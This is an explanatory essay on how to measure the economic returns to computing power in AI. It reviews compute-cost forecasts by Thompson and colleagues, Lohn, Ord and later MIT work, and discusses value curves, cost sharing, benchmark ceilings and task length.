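# Benchmark Error or Economic Value: How to Measure the Returns to Computing Power in AI

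## What the compute-cost forecasts counted as output

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program called a neural network learns a task from examples. Training means feeding the network examples and repeatedly adjusting a large set of numbers in it, called parameters, until its answers are close to the right ones. Running means giving the trained network new questions. Both require enormous amounts of multiplication and addition. Researchers call the amount of this arithmetic "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or by what it costs. A developer pays for training once per model and for running every time somebody uses it.

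Researchers compare networks by testing them on the same benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. Benchmark error is the share of items a network gets wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, "top-1" error is the share of test photographs for which the network's first guess is wrong. Loss is a finer measure of how badly a model predicts data. For a language model, it is the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word). Loss can fall while the number of wrong answers stays the same, because the model may assign lower probability to its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

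Both quantities tend to follow a power law in compute, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor shrinks the error by a constant proportion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. If every tenfold rise in compute cuts the error by about a fifth, and one unit of compute gives an error of 20%, then ten units give about 15.9% and a hundred units about 12.6%. The first nine extra units remove 4.1 percentage points, an average of nearly half a point each, while the next ninety remove 3.3 points, an average of less than a twentieth of a point each.

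Those last figures are marginal returns, the gain from the latest units of compute. Average returns divide the whole gain by all the compute used, and they stay higher for longer because they include the early gains that took little compute. Economists call returns diminishing when each further unit adds less than the one before, though the total still rises.

A compute-cost forecast combines a curve like this one with a price for compute, and predicts that AI progress will stall because the compute it needs will become unaffordable. It also needs a measure of the output that the compute is supposed to produce. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s used benchmark error.

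### From a thousand papers to a price

That forecast came from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They gathered 1,058 research papers in five application areas: image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation, and named-entity recognition (tagging the people, places and organisations in a text). They recorded by hand each model's benchmark performance and how much compute it had used, but the papers often left out the compute. For ImageNet, they found 166 models and could work out the compute for only 62.

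The compute-cost forecasts used two measures of compute. Computation per network pass is the number of operations needed to push one item through the network once, so it reflects the size of the model but not how long it was trained. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by the speed of each and the hours they ran. This comes closer to what a developer pays for, though it also counts capacity that a badly written program leaves idle.

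Next they defined performance as 1 divided by the error rate and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(1/error) = α + β · log(compute)

The slope β is the elasticity of performance with respect to compute, the percentage gain in performance from one per cent more compute. Compute must therefore grow in proportion to performance raised to the power 1/β. For ImageNet, computation per network pass gave a slope of 0.11 and so an exponent of about 9, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would take 2⁹, or about 500, times the compute, and between 128 and roughly 15,000 times across the interval. Compute explained 43% of the variation in error among the 51 models in that regression, leaving much of it to differences in design and data.

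For ImageNet, the regression on hardware burden had a slope of 0.07, which implies an exponent of about 14. The regression used only 13 models, and the slope's standard error of 0.02 allows exponents from roughly 9 to more than 30. Exponents in the other application areas ranged from 7.7 to 50.

Thompson and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect compute to rise steeply with performance. Deep learning works well when a network has more parameters than training examples, so the parameters must grow along with the data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so it grows with the square of the data. In statistical theory, prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. Compute must therefore grow at least as the fourth power of performance, or 16 times for each halving of the error.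 The measured exponents were far above four, which Thompson and colleagues took as a sign that better methods might exist.

The last step was to extend the fitted lines to error rates that nobody had reached and estimate the cost of the compute on the hardware available at the time. The best ImageNet error was then 11.5%, and training such a model cost about a million dollars. Reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion (10¹¹ dollars) if the power law, which the paper calls "polynomial", held. Under an exponential form, in which each tenfold rise in compute adds a fixed amount to performance, the estimate was 10¹⁹ dollars, compared with annual world economic output on the order of 10¹⁴ dollars.

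Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that the two curves fitted the existing data about equally well, so they printed both. The choice of curve changed the forecast price by eight orders of magnitude.

### Which exponent produced the price

The authors' brief for general readers gives an ImageNet exponent of 9 and, a few paragraphs later, a projection that 5% error would require 10⁵ times as much compute. These figures are inconsistent. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3 to the ninth power is only about 1,800. The projection matches an exponent of 14, which gives about 116,000, or roughly 10⁵. The projection for 1% error also fits an exponent of 14, since 11.5 to the fourteenth power is close to the projected fourteen orders of magnitude, while 11.5 to the ninth falls about five orders short.

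The projected costs follow from the 13-model hardware regression. With an exponent of 9 and the same starting cost of $1 million, the 5% target would have cost about $2 billion instead of $100 billion. That is still a lot for an image classifier, but large companies can afford it for a product they expect to sell.

The exponential figure can also be reproduced. In the hardware regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.87 to 1/error. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% raises 1/error from 8.7 to 20, an increase of 11.3, which takes 13 tenfold increases in compute. Multiplying a million dollars by 10¹³ gives the paper's figure of 10¹⁹ dollars.

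In 2022 Thompson and colleagues replaced the preprint with a longer version under the same title, and nearly every number in it moved. They now drew on 1,527 papers, and prices reflected 2022 rates. The measure based on the network's own operations changed as well: it now added up the arithmetic of the whole training run instead of a single pass, so its exponent is not comparable with the old 9. (The text gives this exponent as 12.5 and the regression table as 12.1. The text works from a slope rounded to 0.08.)

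| ImageNet | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Best error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Exponent from network operations (95% interval) | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Exponent from hardware burden | about 14 | 10.8 (9.5 to 12.3) |
| Extra compute to reach 5% error | about 100,000 times | 567 times |
| Cost of 5% error, polynomial form | 10¹¹ dollars | 10⁹ dollars |
| Cost of 5% error, exponential form | 10¹⁹ dollars | 10¹⁴ dollars |

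The projection again depends on the hardware exponent. Cutting error from 9% to 5% is a 1.8-fold improvement, and 1.8 raised to the power 10.8 gives a multiple of about 570 in computing power. In two years, the polynomial model's projected cost of reaching the same target had fallen a hundredfold. Part of the drop came from progress already made, since starting from 9% would have cut the multiple from 116,000 to about 3,700 even with the old exponent of 14. The rest came from the lower exponent.

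The statistical evidence was also stronger by then. Compute now explained 71% of the variation in ImageNet error, and the two ways of measuring compute gave similar exponents. Thompson and colleagues also estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold rise in compute, and the steep dependence on compute remained after they corrected for this. The revision therefore preserves the shape of the curve but shows that the price at its end is fragile, and any verdict about affordability depends on that price.

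### What the authors claimed and what readers took from it

The paper's claim is conditional. It says that extrapolation reveals that progress "along current lines is rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", and concludes that progress in these applications would need much more efficient methods, whether within deep learning or outside it. Directly under the price list, the paper says it does not anticipate that "the computational requirements implied by the targets" will be hit. It offers the numbers to show how much more efficient the field would have to become. It does say that deep learning could not reach the targets on current trends.

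The 2022 version describes two further limits on scope. Thompson and colleagues used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so that error rates would be precise, and therefore left out generative models of language and audio, including the kind behind ChatGPT that write text and code on request. They also counted only the cost of training. The cost of running a model depends on how many people use it and for what, and they had no data on that.

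Other accounts of the work left out most of this. The announcement from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), *The computational limits of deep learning*, described the project as arguing that deep learning "is reaching its computational limits". The same researchers' 2021 article in IEEE Spectrum, which ran under a headline about diminishing returns, projected that the best ImageNet classifier would reach 5% error by 2025, and that getting there would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to make training cheaper, repeats both that projection and the 10⁵-fold multiple as reasons to work on efficiency.

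Some AI researchers read the magazine article as predicting an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, and thought the prediction premature. In AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), a conversation among four of them, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University agreed that brute-force computation was hitting diminishing returns. He expected the need for so much of it to be temporary, because a better theory of why the networks work would show how to remove the waste. Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University objected to judging returns by benchmarks, which he said may be very nice for developing algorithms but do little for humanity. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol gave the example of DeepMind's weather forecasting. Training such a model takes a lot of energy, but if accurate forecasts let households heat less, one would want to compare the energy saved with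 the energy used.

Hauert's remark concerns the gap in the method. The main text of the paper estimates the dollar cost of the compute for each target and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions in pounds. It doesn't estimate what anybody would gain from an image classifier that errs 5% of the time instead of 11.5%. Calling a cost "economically unsustainable" requires comparing it with the benefits, or at least with the funds available.

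For some of the targets, the economic value of the result makes no difference, because nobody can spend 10¹⁹ dollars. Value would also be irrelevant if the exponential form were right, but Thompson's group had treated both forms as live possibilities. Whether to spend 10⁹ or 10¹¹ dollars does depend on what the result is worth. Leaving out economic value is understandable, since the published papers included error rates but not sales figures. The group returned to the choice of measure in later work.

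### Lohn's projection for computer programs

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, approached the question through spending on compute. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) observed that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times more compute than the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, and argued that growth at that rate could not last long. Almost two years later, in *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) asked what further spending would achieve. He measured output by the pass rate, the probability that a program written by the model solves the assigned problem. Writing programs is closer to a commercial task than sorting photographs is.

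Lohn's data came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model at the time. OpenAI had models of several sizes attempt 23 programming problems many times each, and found that the average logarithm of the success rate followed a power law in training compute. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 had cost 100 million dollars to train, then converted compute into dollars and the logarithms back into probabilities. On this curve, a model costing 10 million dollars would succeed about 64% of the time, and one costing 100 million about 74%. Extrapolated beyond the data, the curve reaches roughly 80% for a billion dollars and just over 91% for a trillion. CSET rounds the last figure to 90% in the report's summary.

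On these figures, as the cost of a model rises from $10 million to $100 million, each additional percentage point in the pass rate costs about $9 million. Each point costs about $150 million from $100 million to $1 billion, and around $90 billion from $1 billion to $1 trillion. The average cost per point for the $100 million model is under $1.4 million, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of the next improvement. However, a pass rate cannot go above 100%, so the gains have to shrink near the top even if the model keeps improving in other ways.

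Lohn's own comparison suggests that the trillion-dollar figure is not a good guide to what a high pass rate costs. When he wrote, the record on the full set of programming problems was 94.4%, reached by adapting GPT-4 for programming rather than training a larger model. On his curve, reaching that rate by scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The comparison is a little loose, because the curve describes 23 problems of one difficulty level and the record covers the whole set, on which the public figure for plain GPT-4 was 67%, not 74%. Even so, the difference in problems can't explain why an existing product had already reached a pass rate that would have cost over a quadrillion dollars on his curve.

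Lohn also counted the cost of running a model, which the MIT forecast had set aside. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found a rule for dividing a training budget between a model's size and its data. Under that rule, running costs rise with about the square root of training costs, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about 10 times as much to run. Lohn estimated that a $100 million model would cost 24 cents per thousand tokens of output, twice what OpenAI was charging for GPT-4. He thought smaller models and lower numerical precision brought the true figure nearer to 4 cents. In his view, companies had a strong reason to prefer the smallest model that could do the job.

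He looked for signs of that preference among users and found some evidence about demand, which error curves don't measure. On Hugging Face, a public repository of models, people downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 25 times as often as the largest, although both were free. As he noted, the most capable models of the time were not on the site, so anyone who needed top performance went elsewhere. A free download is also weak evidence of willingness to pay. A small model that runs on a single chip suits students and hobbyists, and the number of them who download it doesn't show how much a software company would spend.

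Lohn also believed that diminishing returns were already slowing the growth of the largest training runs. The supply of hardware has not slowed similarly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, reports in its data collection *AI scaling* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Those chips are used to run models as well as train them, so both observations can be true. Still, buyers have kept paying for compute at a rate that nobody would have expected from the curve for 23 programming problems.

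Lohn's forecast left more room than the earlier one for small gains to be valuable. He wrote that shrinking jumps in performance might continue to justify rising costs, and that a small improvement might "unlock" a valuable or dangerous use. He illustrated this with multiplication. A model writes out a long product one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit spoils the answer, so a slight rise in accuracy on each digit can sharply increase the share of fully correct products. The same might be true of writing a best-selling novel or new malware. He did not estimate what such an unlocked task would be worth, or the pass rate needed to unlock it. He recommended that researchers break important tasks into subtasks whose success rates follow predictable curves, so that investors and governments could see which thresholds could be reached with the next budget.

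## From error to money: the step the forecasts left out

A forecast that AI will become unaffordable needs two curves, one for what a better model costs and one for what it is worth to its users. The MIT and CSET forecasts drew only the cost curve. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The output of AI development is lower error on a fixed test.
2. The compute it takes rises as a high power of the reduction in error.
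3. The amount buyers will pay for lower error does not rise as fast.
4. Progress therefore becomes unaffordable.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that lower error will cost more. The conclusion depends on step 3, a claim about customers. Lohn at least looked at what people downloaded, but the MIT group assumed step 3.

Thompson and colleagues note that weather prediction and oil exploration also improved by using more compute, and that costs grew so much that many of the leading models in both fields now run on some of the world's largest computers. They present this as a possible worry for deep learning. It is also evidence against step 3, since weather services and oil companies kept paying, presumably because they judged the results worth the money.

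At least one buyer behaved as step 3 predicts. According to Wired's *Prepare for Artificial Intelligence to Produce Less Wizardry* (2020), a large European supermarket chain used deep learning to predict daily sales in each store. The new system made a quarter as many errors as the simple statistical method it was meant to replace, partly because it also drew on data about weather, traffic and competitors. The chain decided not to adopt the system because it needed so much computation. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues cite the decision in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021) as a sign that businesses outside the technology industry were starting to avoid the expense. Neither account gives the computing bill or the value of the food saved, so we cannot tell how far the cost exceeded the benefit.

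### When diminishing returns still pay

Let E₀ be today's error and E the error after an improvement. Suppose compute rises as the k-th power of the ratio E₀/E, and value rises as its m-th power:

compute ∝ (E₀/E)^k

value ∝ (E₀/E)^m, and therefore value ∝ compute^(m/k)

Value per unit of compute is then proportional to compute^(m/k − 1), which rises only if m is greater than k. With k = 9, the lower of the two ImageNet exponents from 2020, halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times the compute. Value per unit of compute therefore stays constant only if a model with half the errors is worth 512 times as much. Few products would gain that much value, so step 3 would hold if affordability required such a gain.

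A developer can accept a falling return per dollar as long as the next dollar still brings back more than a dollar. Suppose a model's value in dollars is 10,000 times the square root of the dollars spent on compute. Spending $1 million yields $10 million, or ten dollars for each dollar spent. Spending $4 million yields $20 million, or only five dollars for each dollar spent, but profit rises from $9 million to $16 million. Profit is highest when one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one dollar. The marginal return is 5,000 divided by the square root of the spending, which equals one dollar at $25 million, where the yield is $50 million. Profit shrinks beyond that point and reaches zero at $100 million.

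OpenAI seems to have made a decision of this kind with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. After spending more than $4 million on training, the company found a mistake in its work but left it in because retraining would have cost too much. Thompson and colleagues count this among the early signs of trouble. But a sensible developer would make the same choice if the first $4 million produced a new product and spending another $4 million would have improved it only slightly.

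If $1 million buys the 11.5% error of 2020, and k = 9, then the best spend of $25 million cuts the error only to about 8%. Reaching 5% would cost about $1.8 billion and produce a model worth about $420 million. The forecast would be right that nobody should pay for the 5% model, but there would still be a finite best level of spending rather than a collapse. With this value function, halving the price of compute doubles that level, and doubling the value of every model quadruples it.

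The square-root assumption is stronger than it sounds. If k is 9 and value grows as the square root of compute, then m is 4.5, and a model with half the errors is worth about 23 times as much. The table below keeps the same invented starting point, a $1 million model worth $10 million, and changes only m.

| m | Halving the error multiplies value by | Best spend | Value at that spend | Error reached |
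|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1.1 million | $10 million | 11.3% |
| 3 | 8 | $6 million | $18 million | 9.4% |
| 4.5 | 23 | $25 million | $50 million | 8.0% |
| 6 | 64 | $300 million | $440 million | 6.1% |
| 7 | 128 | $10 billion | $13 billion | 4.1% |
| 9 | 512 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The cost curve is the same in every row, so the best spend rises from about a million dollars to ten billion only because m changes. Neither forecast estimated m.

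### The shape of the value curve

A power law simplifies the algebra, but buyers' gains can follow other shapes. The value curve can flatten as it rises (concave), steepen (convex), stay straight (linear), or jump at a threshold.

If each bad forecast wasted about the same amount of food, the supermarket's gains were probably close to linear in the number of errors. A perfect system would then save the whole cost of bad forecasts and no more. With k = 9, the first 512-fold increase in compute saves half of that cost, and the second saves another quarter.

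Under these assumptions, the best spend on compute grows with the size of the business, as the 0.9 power of the total cost of errors (the exponent is k divided by k + 1). A chain with ten times the sales should therefore spend about eight times as much on its model, even though the extra compute removes only a fifth of the remaining errors. For the same reason, a very large seller of advertising might pay for an improvement too small to notice on a chart of benchmark scores. If it has $100 billion in annual sales, a better ranking of advertisements that raises sales by 0.1% brings in $100 million a year.

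For a concave case there are estimates from Thompson's own group. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, in ordinary jobs. They treat a visual task as a matter of narrowing down possibilities, and assume that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty left to resolve. Psychologists have found such a relationship in reaction times. The share of labour a model saves is then

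(H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required), up to a maximum of 1

where H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is the model's loss, and H_required is the loss that corresponds to the accuracy workers normally achieve. Labour savings rise in proportion as the loss falls, then stop once the model is as accurate as the worker.

To connect labour savings to compute, Li and colleagues adapted an image model to new tasks in 80 set-ups and fitted a curve to the results. They compared a small set-up with a medium one that had 20 times the parameters, five times the training steps and four times the data, and so used about 100 times the training compute. On a task with two possible answers, the share of labour saved rose from 80% to 91%. On one with 500 possible answers, it rose from 35% to 75%. Value therefore grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.03 on the easy task and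 0.17 on the hard one, both far slower than the square root in the invented example. Li and colleagues conclude that the cheapest arrangement is often a moderately accurate model, with people doing the rest of the work.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group, assumed that a vision system saves nothing until it is accurate enough that an employer would keep a human with the same record in the job. At that point it saves all of the worker's time on the task, and further accuracy adds no value. With this single-step value curve, the best amount to spend is either exactly what it costs to reach the threshold or nothing. The slope of the error curve just below the threshold doesn't show whether the last improvement is worth buying.

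Convex value arises when one mistake spoils the whole job, as in Lohn's multiplication example. Light truck drivers inspect their vehicles, and Li and colleagues break the visual part of the inspection into about 20 yes-or-no checks, such as whether there is enough oil. Suppose a driver can skip the inspection only if the model gets all 20 right, and that its mistakes are independent. At 90% accuracy on each check, 12% of inspections are free of error and therefore usable. Raising accuracy to 95% halves the error rate on each check and triples the share of usable inspections to 36%. At 99% accuracy, the share is 82%.

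Even this curve rarely satisfies m > k. With 20 checks and k = 9, this holds only while the model gets more than 31% of individual checks wrong, and at that rate fewer than one inspection in a thousand is free of error. Value per unit of compute is therefore already falling by the time the system is useful. Investment can still pay if the next dollar spent returns more than a dollar.

### One training run, many users

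The supermarket had to weigh the full cost of its system against its own savings. A developer that sells to thousands of customers can divide the fixed cost of training among them. A $100 million training run adds ten cents to the cost of each use if people use the model a billion times, and a tenth of a cent if they use it 100 billion times. The cost of running the model for each use does not shrink in this way.

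Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that running a widely used model costs more than training it. They argue that the total must still exceed the cost of training, so if training is too expensive, the total is too. That is true, but the amount a developer can afford to spend on training depends on the number of customers.

Most of the evidence on sharing the cost of a system among firms comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who asked people familiar with each of some 420 visual tasks how accurate a worker has to be. They then compared the cost of a vision system that accurate with the wages it would replace. In their example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, which comes to about $14,000 a year in wages. A vision system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They assume that the system lasts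 five years and discount future sums at 5%. Over that period, building and maintaining it would cost about $2.9 million, while the bakers' checking would cost about $65,000. No single bakery should buy the system, but 44 bakeries of that size could cover its cost together.

Compute hardly affects the bakery's decision. By the paper's formula, adapting an existing image model with a million pictures takes about three hours on a rented processor and costs $1.20. The true cost is higher because the formula counts each parameter once per picture, while image networks reuse many of theirs. Even if it is a hundred times higher, it is only $120. Someone else already paid for the expensive training run that produced the existing model.

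If every American firm had to build its own systems, it would be worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 23% of the pay now going to visual tasks. With one system per task for the whole country, the share would be 88%. No other change raises the share as much. If firms still built their own systems but each system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share would rise only to 30%. Free data, free compute and a minimal engineering team would raise it to 49%.

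Li and colleagues find an even larger effect. Their share is 10.8% when each firm builds its own system, 96.7% when firms in the same industry group share one, and 99.6% when the whole economy does. This later paper uses a new cost curve and newer wage data, and it counts partly automated tasks only in part, so its lower starting figure does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

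The figures for sharing leave out several obstacles. A supplier has to win over thousands of firms and get access to images that many of them would rather keep private. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may also be no good at finding tumours in ultrasound scans. Svanberg and colleagues therefore doubt that any supplier could capture more than a fraction of its market. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by members of the team, predicts a disruptive phase of automation for tasks already worth automating, then a slower phase that depends on new business models or large falls in cost.

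These two papers provide the best support for step 3. As the cost of a vision system falls, the share of work worth automating grows slowly, and each equal increase in that share requires multiplying the savings or dividing the cost again. The evidence is limited even within computer vision, because about 40% of the tasks in the 2024 paper need more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the data behind its cost curve, though other published curves gave much the same overall result.

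A larger limit is that both papers count only the wages of people who already do the work. They exclude new products and any benefit from exceeding human accuracy. They ignore better-than-human systems, arguing that the cost of accuracy rises so steeply that firms will adopt human-level systems first, and cite Thompson's work on computational limits. Svanberg and colleagues also expect rising costs to slow foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, citing both the 2020 forecast and Lohn. Their evidence for step 3 therefore comes partly from forecasts that had assumed step 3.

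### Ord's paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the strongest case that returns to compute are poor, and he keeps it separate from the question of money. His January 2025 essay for Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox*, starts from the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which relate a language model's loss to its compute, data and number of parameters. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, and on that definition accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. He argues that the famous graphs of these laws look better because their axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data.

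He also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 1/20, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 19%. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but he thinks they have not changed the exponent. The exponent determines how steep the curve is, but affordability also depends on the constant, because a threefold cut in the cost of every model makes more of them worth building.

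In the notation used above, k is 20. Value per unit of compute would hold steady only if each 70-fold increase in compute, which lowers loss by 19%, produced a model worth 70 times as much as the last. A drop of that size does not rule this out, because loss measures surprise per token, which nobody buys. A small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, and Ord himself describes the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as very perceptible.

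Ord grants that financial returns might scale very well even though technical quality scales badly. If returns grew faster than compute, he writes, it would explain why a handful of companies were each investing as much as they could. Profits from one model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran out. His most extreme example is systems that could replace more than half of all human labour, which would justify enormous spending. He presents all this as a possibility and gives no revenue figures. He therefore leaves step 3 open, whereas the earlier forecasts treated it as settled.

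*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea of a threshold to running costs. Its author thinks logarithmic returns probably do limit widespread use, but might matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The author isn't sure whether such thresholds exist. If they do, whether the expensive query is worth running depends on the value of the answer, however small the difference in test scores.

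### What an output measure has to do

A forecast of economic sustainability has to estimate the value curve, so its measure of output must meet four conditions.

- It is comparable with cost. A percentage point of ImageNet error has no exchange rate with the dollar until somebody supplies a value function. Wage savings are in dollars already.

- It counts new tasks. A model may earn back its cost by doing work that its predecessor could not do at all, or that nobody did before. A fixed test misses such gains, and so does a fixed list of existing jobs.

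- It does not run out by construction. Error cannot fall below zero, and savings on a given set of tasks cannot exceed the wages people earn for them. Returns on either measure must shrink near the limit, as they did on Lohn's pass rate.

- Forecasters can observe it before the money is spent. Revenue meets the other three conditions, but it arrives only after a developer has trained a model and found customers for it. A forecast made before the training run needs something that researchers can measure on existing models and that reliably predicts what customers will later pay.

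## One improvement seen as a score, an error rate and a task length

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, and on one prominent test the best score came close to that limit in 14 months. The test, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13%. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%.

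The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in use. That access doesn't seem to explain the rise, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems Epoch had withheld and 25% of the others. Epoch found that this difference was not statistically significant.

The successive gains were 8, 25 and 60 percentage points, but the next model can gain at most 2.4. A forecaster who used this score to measure output would have seen returns accelerate for a year and then fall to almost nothing, however good the next model was at mathematics.

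### When a lead in compute disappears

Neil Thompson's group at MIT, which used benchmark error in its 2020 forecast, has since studied how much such conclusions depend on the measure. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that both start with $1,000 of compute. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other raises its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Each year, hardware does 1.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar for both developers, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far. Effective compute, which counts those algorithmic gains as if they were extra arithmetic, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one.

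To convert compute into loss, they used a scaling law of the kind that DeepMind's Chinchilla study had introduced:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor on the loss, the surprise per token that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. Under this law the gap in loss between the two developers widens for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero as both approach the same floor. The low-budget, or "meek", models end up almost as good as the most expensive ones.

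The market data only partly fitted this argument. Commercial models in a fixed price band had quickly narrowed the gap to the best score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues were also unsure whether the argument would hold if training methods changed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, can teach skills that go beyond imitating human text.

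A year later the same three researchers and two colleagues traced the convergence to the measure itself. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure P(C) that changes smoothly with effective compute C and never falls as C rises. One developer multiplies its compute by a each year and a richer one by b, where b > a > 1. They call the measure meek if the richer developer's lead always dies out, whatever the growth rates and the starting compute C₀:

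P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows

They call every other measure mighty. Their first theorem states that any measure with a ceiling is meek. The proof takes two lines and assumes nothing about AI. Both developers' scores keep rising but cannot pass the ceiling, so they converge on the same highest value and the difference between them vanishes. The 2025 result is a special case, because loss has a floor, which is equivalent to a ceiling on performance.

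A measure without a ceiling is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C tends to zero, provided that its slope against log log C eventually settles into rising or falling. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t·log b + log C₀ and t·log a + log C₀, and their ratio approaches the constant log b/log a as t grows. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a difference, so the developers' gap in log log C approaches a constant, while their gap in any measure that grows more slowly shrinks to zero. Log log C grows extremely slowly, since squaring the compute adds only 0.69 to it. A measure that grows as log C, or as any positive power of C, is therefore mighty.

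Chess ratings, for example, can be converted into strength scores, where a player with strength x beats one with strength y in x/(x + y) of games. Strength can grow without limit, but the share of games won can't exceed 100%. Chess programs could keep getting stronger over many more orders of magnitude of compute, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. Someone who only wants to beat people therefore has no reason to pay for a stronger program, unlike someone who wants to beat other programs.

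The theorem is of limited use for forecasting affordability because it concerns whether a richer developer keeps its lead, and a lead can last while returns to compute collapse. A measure that grows as log C is mighty, yet each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Fogelson and colleagues themselves say that the commercial case for more compute depends on which measures developers can turn into money. In some contests, the value of a lead doesn't depend on its size. If a contract goes to the best bidder, a tiny lead on a test where scores are already near the maximum can be worth the whole contract.

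### What halving the error costs

The same paper derives how error on a test responds to training compute. If L is the part of the loss above the floor, the chance of producing one correct token is about e^(−L). An answer that needs T independent tokens is then entirely right with probability e^(−LT), which is close to 1 − LT when errors are rare. The error rate is therefore about LT, and halving it means halving L.

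L falls as compute to the power −0.155, so halving L takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues round this to 90. The exponent of 0.155 is roughly three times the 1/20 that Ord took from OpenAI's 2020 laws, and it implies a smaller increase in compute than the 512-fold increase in the first ImageNet forecast.

With the formula above, raising compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers total loss by about 5%, from about 1.90 to 1.80. The part above the floor drops from 0.20 to 0.10, so by this reasoning the model makes half as many mistakes. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, but each extra nine takes about 2.8 million times the compute.

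### From one step to a long task

A model that makes half as many mistakes can work for longer before it makes one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests hide this gain. As with the 20 checks of the truck inspection, they assume that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps H at which its success rate falls to s is

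H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% step accuracy, the task length for the same success rate rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds only 0.9 percentage points on a chart of accuracy but shows up as a tenfold increase on a chart of task length.

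To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the right total in fewer than half of its runs.

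Larger models lasted for more turns, although most of them scored almost the same on the first turn. The gains did not appear to shrink as models grew, but each family had at most four sizes, too few to establish a scaling law.

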